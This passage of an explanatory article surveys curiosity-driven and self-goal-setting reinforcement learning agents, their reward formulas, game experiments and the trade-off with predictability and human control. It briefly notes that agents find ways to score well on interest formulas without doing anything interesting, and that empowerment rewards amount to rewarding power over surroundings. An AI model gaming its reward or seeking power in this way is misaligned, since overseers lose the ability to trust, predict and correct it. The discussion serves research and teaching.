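# Curiosity-driven AI that sets its own goals, and what it costs in predictability

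## What does it mean for an AI to be curious and to set its own goals?

Curiosity-driven artificial intelligence is a branch of machine learning in which designers reward a system for learning about its surroundings, either in addition to the reward for an assigned task or in place of it. Researchers have worked on the idea since about 1990. Some of the resulting systems use curiosity only to search more thoroughly for solutions to a given problem. Others set their own goals, practise reaching them and move on to new ones, and a few design small experiments to answer questions that no person posed. Such a system might pick up skills and knowledge that its designers never thought to ask for, but it is also harder to predict.

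### A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from the consequences of its actions. For example, a household robot might be switched on in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot is the *agent*, and the kitchen is the *environment*. The robot senses its situation through cameras and joint sensors, then acts by pulling a handle, rolling forward or closing its gripper. The rule that turns the current situation into the next action is the agent's *policy*. After each action the robot receives a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, usually counting distant rewards for less than immediate ones. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that in the traditional set-up, the agent has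 no access to the formula behind the reward and gets only the scores for what it has tried.

Suppose the owner wants a clean mug on the table, and the robot gets one point when the mug arrives and nothing before that. A score for doing what people specified is called an *extrinsic reward*. In an unfamiliar kitchen, a robot that moves more or less at random will almost never put a mug on a table, so it will score zero on nearly every attempt, whether the attempt was promising or hopeless.

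Many agents also contain a *world model*, which predicts what the agent's actions will lead to. For example, the robot's world model may predict that pulling the left-hand handle will open a drawer, when in fact it opens the dishwasher. The difference between the prediction and what happened is the *prediction error*, and training uses it to correct the model. A robot with a good world model can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model before it moves. Designers can also use the model to compute a *curiosity reward*, an extra score the robot gets whenever it meets or learns something new. This gives the robot a reason to open an unopened cupboard even when there is no mug in sight. Researchers have proposed several formulas for this reward, and they lead to quite different behaviour.

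A curiosity reward is a form of *intrinsic motivation*, a drive computed from the agent's own learning or experience rather than from an outside task. The term comes from psychology, where Richard Ryan and Edward Deci defined it as doing an activity for its inherent satisfaction. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, start from that definition and warn computer scientists not to confuse "intrinsic" with "internal". A child who does his mathematics homework because he enjoys it is intrinsically motivated. A child who does it to escape punishment has an extrinsic motive that comes from outside. A child who does it because he expects it to get him the job he dreams of is also extrinsically motivated, even though his motive is internal.

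A robot's reward for keeping its battery charged comes from a sensor inside the machine, but it works like hunger, which Oudeyer and Kaplan don't count as intrinsic. By their criterion, a reward is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, such as what the agent expected with what it observed, or the new with the familiar, regardless of what the information is about. A reward for surprising readings therefore qualifies whether the readings come from the camera or the battery gauge.

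### From hungry rats to curious controllers

In the 1930s and 1940s, many psychologists believed that everything an animal does serves to get food, reproduce or avoid injury. *Curiosidad y exploracion* (Berlyne, 1970), the Spanish version of Daniel Berlyne's 1966 *Science* article, gathered the evidence against this view. A hungry rat may spend time exploring something new before it eats. Monkeys in a closed box worked for up to 19 hours at a stretch to open a door and see what was in the next room. *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) adds that Harry Harlow's monkeys solved mechanical puzzles without being given food. Some psychologists tried to save the theory by adding a drive to explore alongside hunger and thirst, but Robert White objected in 1959 that exploration does not correct any deficit in the body.

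Berlyne also tied curiosity to uncertainty, which can be calculated. He and his colleagues showed people literary quotations, each with two or three possible authors and the number of schoolteachers out of a hundred who had supposedly picked each one. People were more curious when there were three candidates than when there were two, and when the supposed votes were more evenly spread. The number of alternatives and the evenness of their probabilities determine uncertainty in information theory, the mathematics of communication. Berlyne distinguished this *epistemic* curiosity, which aims at knowledge, from the *perceptual* curiosity that a novel sight or sound arouses.

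Researchers began building curiosity into machines at the start of the 1990s. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described a system with a controller that acts and a world model that predicts, a pairing that has lasted. It defined curiosity as the desire to improve the world model. An earlier design by Jürgen Schmidhuber had rewarded the controller wherever the model predicted badly. As the model learned, the reward fell and the controller moved on, an effect he called boredom. But predictions about random parts of an environment stay bad however long the system practises, so the 1991 system instead rewarded expected improvement in the predictions, in addition to any external reward. In an artificial world of 100 states, where only some reactions were random, the world model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random search. That world was very small,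 and the test measured only prediction quality, with no task to perform.

Researchers in developmental robotics arrived at similar mechanisms by building robots to study how children learn. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) asked whether a machine could have the kind of motivation that makes exploration rewarding for a child, and proposed a mechanism called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. In 2020, Colas and colleagues described the field as converging with reinforcement learning. They distinguish motivations based on prediction, as in Schmidhuber's work, from motivations based on competence, which reward an agent for mastering goals it has generated itself. They call agents of the second kind *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "goal".

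Machines of this kind are easier to study than monkeys in one respect. Kidd and Hayden note that an observer often cannot tell curiosity from information-seeking for gain, since a monkey that works for a view of its surroundings may be looking for something it can use. With a controller like Schmidhuber's, a researcher can read the code to see what is rewarded.

### Four degrees of self-direction

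An agent can be curious without choosing its own goals, and systems said to "set their own goals" differ considerably in how much the machine decides.

| Degree of self-direction | What the robot does in the kitchen | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring to finish a given task | Opens unfamiliar cupboards while looking for the mug | The task and its reward |
| Choosing subgoals | Empties the sink so that it can reach the mug | The final goal |
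| Choosing goals | With no orders, picks "stack the bowls", practises it, then picks something harder | The goals it can represent and, often, the test of success |
| Choosing which questions matter | Sets up a trial to find out whether the oven heats evenly | The standard for a good question |

When an agent explores for the sake of a given task, its curiosity serves that task and tends to fade. Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) observe in *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* that an agent earns nothing more for rediscovering what it already knows, so the external reward comes to dominate the total. The agent's subgoals also remain tied to someone's request. Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of a child who dislikes cycling but cycles to the court because she loves tennis. Similarly, an owner who asks for a mug and finds that the agent has emptied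 the sink may be surprised, but can work out why.

Choosing goals is different because the behaviour can't be traced back to a request. Agent57, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2020, picks a setting at the start of each training episode that determines how much its intrinsic reward counts relative to its extrinsic reward. Its developers presented the mechanism that picks the setting as a way of shaping the reward, separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that if one counts this mechanism as part of the agent, the same algorithm becomes autotelic. Whether a system sets its own goals can thus depend on what one counts as part of the system, and a more informative question is which parts of the goal-setting people have fixed. An agent could in principle learn how to represent goals, which goals are available to it (its *goal space*), which of them to pursue next, and how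 to tell when it has reached one. Simple autotelic agents learn only which goal to pursue next, and their designers specify the rest. A robot whose goal space consists of the positions of objects can decide to move the salt to the windowsill, but it can't choose a goal that isn't a position, such as making the soup taste better.

Herrmann and colleagues divide science into finding answers to given questions and coming up with good questions, and say that finding answers is arguably just the standard problem of computer science. "Which cupboard holds the mugs?" is a given question, and a robot can answer it by opening every door. However well it searches, this will not lead it to ask why the milk at the back of the fridge keeps freezing. To come up with a question like that, the robot needs a way to rank the things it does not know by how much it would gain from learning them.

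In this design, the controller writes each experiment as a small program that returns yes or no. The world model predicts the answer before the experiment runs, and the controller gets the largest reward when a confident prediction turns out to be wrong. Each step slightly reduces the reward, which favours short experiments. The design includes both experiments carried out in an environment and pure thought experiments, but so far the two have run only separately, in small simulations.

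This machine has wide freedom in what it asks, but people set the limits. Its questions must have computable yes-or-no answers, and a good question is defined as one that upsets this particular world model with little effort, whether or not anybody needs the answer. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* classes intrinsic motivation in general as an engineered reward. The agent did not choose its sensors, its available actions or its standard for choosing questions. People are in a comparable position, since evolution gave us our general motivation to explore, according to *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*. Still, a designer who rewards surprising outcomes does not specify what those outcomes will be.

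### Predictability and controllability

*Predictability* is how well an observer can say in advance what a system will do or produce. *Controllability* is how reliably people can direct, limit or stop it, whether or not they can predict it.

A strong chess engine's moves are unpredictable, because anyone who could predict them all could play just as well. But its aim is predictable. It will play chess and probably win, and its user can close the program in the middle of a game. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes narrow AI in general as predictable in scope and behaviour, though its results may not be. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans, even knowing its final goals. His argument is about specific actions, so we can still predict that the engine will probably win.

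If a goods train's brakes fail as it rolls downhill, an engineer can use the gradient and the train's weight to work out when it will reach each bridge, but nobody can stop it.

Predictability also differs from reliability, because a system can fail in a perfectly regular way, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) notes. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5 per cent. The performance of one can be forecast quite well just from how winding the road is, so a passenger could keep it off winding roads. No simple formula captures when some of the others fail. The paper asks for forecasts of whether a system will perform well and safely in a given case, not of everything it does, since people often use AI for output they could not have produced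 themselves.

The two properties affect each other. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines control as the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour at any time, and endorses the view that effective human control requires predictability. A person can control the chess engine without predicting its moves, by closing the program, but only because nothing irreversible happens between moves. If the kitchen robot sets a sealed jar on a lit hob, its owner has perhaps a minute to act, and a stop button helps only if the owner foresees the danger. How much foresight a person needs to control a system depends on how quickly harm can follow and whether anyone can undo it.

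With the chess engine, knowing its aim makes up for not being able to predict its moves. When an agent chooses its own goals, an observer has to forecast the goals as well as the moves. This unpredictability is what attracts many researchers. Colas and colleagues write that the range of an autotelic agent's behaviours may become intractable for the experimenter, and call this "perhaps the most interesting feature of such agents". They compare such agents with *open-ended systems*, which keep producing things that are new to an observer but that the observer can still learn from. A good open-ended system is expected to produce things nobody could have predicted. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* instead puts predictability ahead of performance. A self-directed agent might find things nobody thought to ask for, but people give up some foresight, and perhaps some control, by letting it choose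 its own goals.

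## How is curiosity turned into a reward?

For a reinforcement learner to be curious, somebody has to express curiosity as a number that a program can compute after every action. The simplest way to use that number is to add it to the reward for the task, after multiplying it by a weight:

R = E + w × C

The agent's total reward is E + wC, where E is the extrinsic reward, C is the curiosity reward and w is the weight on curiosity. If w is zero, the agent is rewarded only for the task, and if there is no E, it is rewarded only for curiosity. Suppose a kitchen robot gets 1 point for delivering a mug and a curiosity reward of 0.25 for each surprise. Four surprises are worth as much as delivering the mug if w is 1, but it takes 400 if w is 0.01. Researchers often pick the weight by hand, though some algorithms adjust it during training.

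It is harder to decide what C should measure. Five quantities come up again and again in the research.

### Prediction error

The cheapest measure is the squared gap between what the world model predicted and what the agent then observed:

C = (observed − predicted)²

For a camera image, the program adds up the squared differences between the predicted and actual values of all the numbers that describe the image. An agent with a world model already computes this error to train the model, so using it as a reward takes almost no extra computation. The robot heads for whatever its model predicts badly and moves on as the model improves.

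A curious agent can get stuck on anything random. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a thought experiment in which an agent finds a television showing static and keeps watching because it can never learn to predict the next picture.

In the kitchen example, the robot can operate two devices. A light with a loose wire comes on at random half the time when the robot flicks its switch, and a coffee machine always beeps when the robot presses its button. Before each attempt, the world model predicts the probability that the device will respond, starting at 0.5 for both. For the light, 0.5 is also the best possible prediction. Since the outcome is either 1 or 0, the prediction is always off by 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25. For the coffee machine, practice moves the prediction to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the error falls.

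| Visit | Error at the light | Error at the coffee machine | Progress at the light | Progress at the coffee machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | | |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 |

On the first visit, the two devices give the same reward. From the second visit on, a robot that seeks prediction error prefers the light and will keep flicking the switch. More training makes this worse, because as the model gets better at predicting the rest of the kitchen, everything else becomes less rewarding compared with the light.

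### Learning progress and compression

The last two columns of the table show what happens if the designer rewards the fall in the error instead:

C = error before learning − error after learning

A robot that seeks progress gets no reward from the light. From the coffee machine it gets rewards of 0.09, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03, and then it has little left to learn there and goes elsewhere. Its total reward from the machine can never exceed its initial error of 0.25, whereas the robot that seeks error can get 0.25 from the light any number of times.

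The general version of this reward comes from Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*. After each time step, the program scores the old world model and the newly trained one on everything the agent has experienced so far:

C = cost(old model, history) − cost(new model, history)

Both models have to be tested on the same history. Otherwise a robot could turn from the flickering light to a blank wall and earn a reward because its error dropped, even though it had learned nothing.

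The model can be scored by the sum of its squared errors, but it could then get a perfect score by memorising the whole history. Schmidhuber therefore prefers to score it by the length of the shortest description the agent has found for its history. This length is the number of bits needed to write down the model plus the number needed to list every case where the model was wrong. The reward is the number of bits that the latest improvement saves, which he calls compression progress.

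Suppose the robot has noted every minute whether the fridge motor was running. After 1,000 minutes, the raw record takes 1,000 bits. The robot then learns that the motor runs for ten minutes and rests for twenty. Writing down that rule might take 60 bits, and listing ten exceptions at about 10 bits each takes another 100. The record has shrunk from 1,000 bits to 160, so the robot earns a reward of 840. A record of 1,000 flicks of the faulty light still takes about 1,000 bits however long the robot studies it, so the robot earns no reward for it.

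Schmidhuber illustrates the same point with red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains white noise. An agent rewarded for compression progress only has to learn to open the next red box. He makes the very broad claim that this one formula explains why babies get bored both by what they already understand and by what they can't understand at all, and that it also accounts for science, art, music and jokes. The systems he had actually built by then were approximations that used only part of their history, because the computation needed to rescore everything keeps growing as the agent gets older.

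Learning progress has other practical weaknesses. An agent has to try something for a while before it can detect improvement, and some skills show none for a long time. If errors vary widely between attempts, the agent must also average over many attempts to distinguish a real decrease from chance variation.

### Information gain

An agent can also be rewarded for how much an observation changes its beliefs about how the world works. If the agent gave hypothesis h a probability p(h) before the observation and q(h) after it, the information gain is

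C = Σ q(h) × log₂ [q(h) / p(h)]

where Σ means adding up over all the hypotheses. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that a certain switch always turns on the extractor fan or never does. One press settles the question and earns 1 bit, and a second press earns nothing. At the faulty light, the early presses teach the robot that the light is random. After that its beliefs hardly change, so the reward dwindles towards zero. The agent can also work out before acting how much it expects to learn, by averaging over the outcomes it considers possible. This makes information gain a natural reward for designing experiments.

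A neural network does not store a list of hypotheses with probabilities, so programmers have to approximate. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) used an agent called Dreamer, which learns its own compact description of each situation from camera images. The reward compared the description Dreamer predicted before seeing the next image with the one it formed afterwards. At the faulty light, such an agent would give "on" and "off" equal probability, then see that the light is on and become certain, which would earn it a reward of 1 bit on every press. The formula was meant to measure what the agent learned about how the light works, but it measures what the agent learned about whether the light is on, so the noisy-TV problem returns.

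### State entropy

A simpler idea is to reward the agent for visiting many different situations, or *states*. If p(s) is the share of its time that the agent has spent in state s, the entropy of its visits is

H = −Σ p(s) × log₂ p(s)

If a robot divides its time equally among four rooms, the entropy of its visits is 2 bits. If it spends 97 per cent of its time in the kitchen and 1 per cent in each of the other rooms, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. A designer can turn this measure into a reward by giving the robot −log₂ p(s) at each step, where p(s) is the share of its time spent in its current state s (here, the room). The second robot would then receive 6.6 bits for entering a neglected room and 0.04 for staying in the kitchen.

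The agent can earn this reward without a world model, but also without understanding anything. A robot could get the maximum score by spending equal time in all four rooms, without ever touching a handle. The score also depends on what counts as a state. If every distinct camera image is a state, a television showing static produces new states endlessly.

Mantiuk and colleagues ran into a related problem when they rewarded Dreamer for reaching rarely visited states. Dreamer's descriptions of its surroundings kept changing slightly as it learned, so familiar places still counted as new. This agent had the least varied observations and actions of all the agents they tested.

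### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much influence the agent's actions have over what it will observe next. For a state s it is

𝓔(s) = max I(S′; A | s)

A is the action, S′ is the state that follows, and I is their *mutual information*, the number of bits an observer learns about the result by knowing the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the robot stands in front of four buttons that do four different things, its empowerment is 2 bits. If all four buttons only set off the faulty light, its empowerment is zero, because the result doesn't depend on which button it pressed.

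An agent that seeks empowerment is therefore not drawn to randomness. But the reward for being in a place doesn't fade as the place becomes familiar, so the agent may find a spot with plenty of options and stay there. If it has never tried a tool, its world model may also predict no benefit from picking the tool up. Calculating empowerment in a large environment takes a lot of computation, and a reward for influence is inherently a reward for gaining power over one's surroundings.

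### Curiosity in video games

Prediction error became popular again in the late 2010s, after reinforcement learners began playing video games directly from screen images. Predicting every pixel of the next image is hard and mostly pointless. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves in a breeze. The agent can't predict where each leaf will be, so it stays curious about the leaves even though they make no difference to it.

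They solved this by computing the error on a filtered version of the image. They trained one network to predict, from two successive images, which action the agent had taken between them. To do this well, the network has to represent the things that the agent's actions affect, but it doesn't need to represent the leaves. A second network then predicted the filtered version of the next image, and its squared error became the curiosity reward.

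Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a nine-room maze in the shooting game *Doom*, where the agent got a point only for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, the same learning algorithm without curiosity never found it, while the curious agent learned to find it every time. The researchers then replaced 40 per cent of the agent's view with white noise. The curious agent still got a perfect score, but a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse. From 350 steps away, only the agent with filtered curiosity ever succeeded, in 66 per cent of its runs, which probably means two out of three, since there seem to have been only three runs per method.

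An agent driven by curiosity alone got through more than 30 per cent of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It learned to dodge and kill enemies, although it received no reward for doing so. Dying sent it back to scenery it could already predict, so it got more reward by staying alive. A pit at 38 per cent of the level took a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross, and the agent never got past it. On the third level, an agent that had trained on the first level got worse with further practice. It had reached a point it couldn't pass, and once everything before that point had become predictable, it received almost no reward and its skills decayed.

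A year later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, removed the task reward from 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They defined curiosity as *surprisal*:

C = −log p(what happened)

where p is the probability that the world model had given to the actual outcome. With a standard assumption about how errors are distributed, this comes down to the squared error again. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, since an agent can learn a lot about a game's scoring just by trying to stay alive.

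In about three-quarters of the Atari games, agents with the filter from the *Doom* experiments scored more points than an agent pressing buttons at random, even though their training didn't use points. In *Breakout*, knocking out bricks leaves increasingly complicated patterns, so a curious agent keeps hitting the ball. In two-player *Pong* with curiosity on both sides, the rallies grew so long that the game software broke down. But in a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, curious agents did worse than random play. Another experiment combined the task reward, weighted 1.0, with curiosity, weighted 0.01. Without any tuning, adding curiosity improved scores in four of five Atari games where points are rare.

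Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games partly because designers arrange games to keep showing players something new. Kitchens and factories aren't designed to reward exploration, so we can infer less from these results about how well curiosity would work there.

They also tested the noisy-TV problem with a television in another nine-room maze, which had a single reward at the far end. Before the television was added, agents with curiosity typically learned to reach the reward every time, while agents without it never did. When the maze had a television and the agent could switch it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the reward after a long time.

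The filter could not be expected to help here. It ignores leaves in a breeze because the agent has no effect on them, but this television changes channel whenever the agent presses the button, and the agent can't predict what will appear. According to the study, even a perfect world model would leave the agent seeking whatever has the most random outcome. The environment doesn't have to be truly random, either. If the robot can't see the thermostat inside the fridge, or its model is too crude to capture how the thermostat works, the motor's hum will keep surprising it just as the light does.

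Two months later, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that trains one neural network to predict another's output for each image. The other network's connections are set at random and never changed. The trained network predicts poorly on unfamiliar images and well on familiar ones, so its error works as a measure of novelty. The correct answer for a given image is always the same, so the network doesn't have to predict anything random. A stream of images that never repeat could still keep producing rewards. The method was the first to beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge* without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Earlier agents had struggled to score at all in the game because points are so rare.

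Some of the gains in this period came from better learning algorithms rather than better curiosity rewards. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) paired several curiosity rewards with the same modern learning algorithm and compared them on *Montezuma's Revenge*. An older reward, based on estimating how often the agent had seen similar images, matched the newer ones and reached 5,000 points. Each method also did better than originally reported, mostly because the original experiments had used a weaker learning algorithm. The comparison was a little unfair to random network distillation, because it left out other techniques that had been critical to that method's results.

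In 2017, Pathak and colleagues considered rewarding learning progress but wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still called robust exploration around noisy televisions an open problem. It proposed a return to learning progress, citing evidence that people monitor their own progress when they explore.

### Curiosity against competence

Most of these experiments tested one form of curiosity at a time. Mantiuk and colleagues tested novelty, information gain and empowerment in the same small grid world, where they could also see which agents died. The grid contained walls, lava that killed the agent, and slippery ice on which the agent could not control where it ended up. The first agents knew their position and direction exactly and had 10,000 steps to explore.

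The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but it kept returning to the ice to improve its predictions and often slid into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. When the researchers added the two rewards, the agent explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it learned that it couldn't control what happened there. It discovered more new states per death than the agents with only one type of reward.

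The researchers then repeated the test with Dreamer, which had to learn from images what its world contained. Adding the two rewards together still helped, but less clearly. In further tests, Dreamer explored simpler worlds out of curiosity, and the researchers then measured how well it could reach goals in new layouts. Novelty and information gain prepared it best for fully predictable worlds, and empowerment for worlds with random changes. An information-gain agent became fixated on randomly moving walls and rarely reached a goal. Empowerment agents in predictable worlds settled in open areas far from obstacles, which the study calls a "comfort zone". In random worlds, they roamed because standing still no longer kept their options open.

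This suggests that some reward for control could make the kitchen robot's exploration safer as well as more efficient. An agent that avoids what it can't control has some reason to keep away from a pan of hot oil. The grids were very small, though, and the researchers combined the two rewards only by adding or multiplying them, so the results don't show how much weight control should get.

### Children, adults and agents in the same game

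None of these results shows whether the formulas resemble human curiosity. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, compared people and machines in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game modelled on *Minecraft*. Players find food and water, fight off monsters and make tools. Some steps depend on others, as when a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal. A player who dies loses everything and starts again on a new map.

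The researchers analysed the play of 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults. Each played for up to 20 minutes, with no stated objective and no visible score. The children took more than 1,300 actions on average and the adults more than 2,700. One group of agents had a reward based on entropy and another had one based on information gain. For comparison, a third group got points for the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe, and a fourth acted at random. Each trained group had 13 agents, and each agent learned for a million time steps.

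Adults did better than both groups of curiosity-driven agents on all five of the study's measures of exploration, which covered achievements and how much of the map a player visited. Children covered more of the map than the information-gain agents but otherwise did about as well. The information-gain agents beat the entropy agents on four of the five measures. The study's preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), reports that the agents needed over 100 times as many interactions with the game as people did to reach similar scores.

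Unlike the agents, which began with no prior knowledge, people already knew that wood comes from trees and that monsters are best avoided. In addition, 77 per cent of the children and 54 per cent of the adults had played *Minecraft*, although this seems to have made little difference to their scores. The comparison therefore shows that people explore much better than these agents, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better motives and how much from prior knowledge.

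The researchers also calculated each player's entropy, information gain and empowerment, whether or not the player had been trying to increase them. Adults who scored higher on any of the three reached more achievements. Among children, this held for entropy and empowerment but not for information gain. A child can gain plenty of information in this sense by trying every action everywhere, even though most of those actions do nothing. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily throughout. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that agents might do well if rewarded for variety early on and for control later.

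They also conclude that empowerment seems to drive human exploration. The evidence is weaker than it looks because of how they measured empowerment. They summed it over all the states in the game, and states a player had never tried counted for little. Players who get further in the game, for whatever reason, will therefore tend to score higher. Training an agent on empowerment would have been a more direct test, but they didn't do this because it takes too much computation at this scale.

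The entropy agents achieved less entropy than the other trained agents, even though entropy was their only curiosity reward. The researchers measured entropy on a short summary of the game: what the player was facing, what it was carrying and whether its health or supplies had just improved. But the agents had to estimate it from everything in view, so a slightly different arrangement of trees could count as something new. The variety they produced was in details that no human player would have noticed.

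Some players talked to themselves, and goals such as "I need meat!" made up 21 per cent of the children's remarks and 10 per cent of the adults'. Among the ten children who spoke often enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often also reached more achievements per game (a correlation of 0.80). How often they asked questions had no detectable relationship with achievements. Ten children is a small sample, and the keenest players may have talked more about what they wanted to do. The agents in the study, however, could not set themselves goals like finding meat, because they received only a score for each step.

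## How does an agent generate its own goals and questions?

An agent needs more than a score for each step to set itself a goal such as finding meat. Autotelic agents choose, practise and check their goals in a loop. Recent systems use similar loops to invent programming puzzles and scientific hypotheses.

### The autotelic loop

Suppose the kitchen robot has no orders. It repeats five steps:

1. The robot represents its goal space. If the goals are positions of objects, each one is an object plus a set of coordinates.
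2. It picks a goal, such as moving the salt to the windowsill.
3. It attempts the goal. The policy receives the goal as an input along with the camera image, so the same policy can behave differently when the goal is to put the salt in the cupboard.
4. A program scores the attempt by measuring how far the salt ended up from the target. Anything within 3 centimetres might count as a success. Colas and colleagues call this test the goal-achievement function.
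5. Training adjusts the policy, and the robot also updates its record of how often it succeeds at goals of this kind.

The robot uses that record to decide where practice pays. After 40 attempts at each of four goals, it might look like this:

| Goal | Success rate, first 20 attempts | Success rate, last 20 attempts | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the fridge | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Move the salt to the windowsill | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
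| Turn on the faulty light with one flick | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Balance an egg on its end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that follows learning progress will practise with the salt until its success rate levels off. It should still try the other goals now and then, because the egg task may become possible once the robot has learned to grip gently.

In *Control What You Can*, Blaes, Vlastelica Pogančić and colleagues (2019) tested an agent of this kind in a simulated arena. The agent could move around, pick up a tool and use it to shift a heavy object. The arena also held two decoys: an object that failed to respond in half of the attempts, and one that moved at random whatever the agent did. The researchers told the agent which of its input numbers belonged together, but not what they meant or whether it could control them. The agent chose which object to practise on, and the simulation supplied a random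 target position.

At first the agent had no progress to measure, so it used surprise to choose what to practise. When it bumped into the tool by accident, the tool moved unexpectedly, so the agent practised with it more. It also learned which skills prepare for others, such as fetching the tool before approaching the heavy object. Because of the decoys, no agent could average more than 70 per cent success. After ten million steps, this agent could control everything controllable.

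In a second simulation, a robot had to use a hook to move a box. Agents rewarded for surprise or prediction error slowly learned to reach for things but never learned to use the hook. An agent that chose its goals by learning progress mastered all the tasks. One conventional learner that divided its practice equally among the tasks also mastered them all, but it needed more practice.

Keeping a separate record for each goal becomes impractical when there are very many goals. *MAGELLAN* (2025) describes an agent based on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text. The agent learns to predict its own progress, even on goals it has never tried. It mastered every goal in a test world called Little-Zoo, where earlier methods failed unless experts gave them extensive knowledge, such as which goals resemble each other.

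### Why goals of middling difficulty win

Many systems prioritise goals that the agent reaches only some of the time, because reinforcement learning works by comparing better attempts with worse ones. If a robot drops an egg on all eight attempts, every attempt scores zero, and training has no basis for favouring one grip over another. Opening a fridge on all eight attempts is just as uninformative. If the robot gets the salt onto a windowsill in three of eight attempts, training can reinforce whatever it did differently in those three.

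If the chance of success is p, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5. With a 50 per cent chance of success, eight attempts include both a success and a failure more than 99 per cent of the time. With a 1 per cent chance, they include both only about 8 per cent of the time, so most of the practice is wasted.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies this rule directly. A language model writes optimisation problems, and the current solver tries each one eight times. Problems it solves one to six times are eligible for training. The system draws half of its practice from the hardest of these, which the solver gets right only once or twice.

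However, medium difficulty is only a proxy for learning progress. The faulty light has a 50 per cent success rate, so it looks like an ideal goal under this rule, and the noisy-TV problem returns.

### PowerPlay and the simplest unsolved problem

In the kitchen example, the designer defines the goal space. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a system that could in principle choose from every task a computer program can describe. PowerPlay searches for a new task and a change to its own problem-solving program at the same time. It accepts the first pair that meets three conditions:

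- The old program cannot solve the new task.
- The changed program can solve it.
- The changed program can still solve every task the system has accepted before.

PowerPlay then starts searching for the next pair. The "simplest" problem is the one that takes the least time to invent, solve and check. PowerPlay can therefore find the right difficulty without success rates, since each new task lies just beyond what it can already do.

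Suppose a robot run by PowerPlay can stack two bowls. "Stack three bowls" counts as a new task only if the robot's method fails with three. If the method works for any number of bowls, stacking more of them never counts as a new task, and the robot has to look for something it can't do.

Schmidhuber argues that searching for tasks and solutions together may be faster than searching for solutions alone, because the system can often invent an easy task instead of getting stuck on a hard one. It can also set itself the task of solving an old problem faster or with less memory. He suggests requiring a minimum saving, so that the system doesn't spend all its time on tiny improvements.

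The third condition protects old skills, and checking it can take most of the computing time. If the program is built from separate modules, the system has to retest only the tasks that depend on the module it changed. A more lenient version lets the system get worse at some old tasks as long as its average performance doesn't fall.

None of the three conditions requires a task to be worth solving. At the start, even copying an input to an output qualifies. Schmidhuber hopes that the skills will turn out useful later, as the skills infants learn through play do, but PowerPlay is biased toward whatever is quickest to find and check.

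### Using a language model to judge what is interesting

A robot that seeks learning progress could spend forever rearranging cutlery, because each slightly new pattern takes a little practice. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) use this example in *OMNI* to argue that it isn't enough for a task to be learnable. They also doubt that anyone can write a formula for interest, because agents tend to find ways to score well on such formulas without doing anything interesting. They instead ask a language model which tasks are interesting, since it was trained on a great deal of writing about what interests or bores people.

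OMNI first gives each task a weight based on learning progress. It then prompts a language model with a list of what the agent can already do, and the model labels each remaining task as interesting or boring to people. OMNI multiplies the weights of the tasks labelled boring by 0.001. If ten tasks show equal progress and the model labels only one as interesting, that task's share of the practice rises from 10 per cent to about 99 per cent.

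The researchers tested OMNI in a version of Crafter without hunger or monsters. They treated 15 of the game's own tasks as interesting and added 90 boring variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, and so on up to ten. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. A task counted as learned if the agent's success rate reached 20 per cent.

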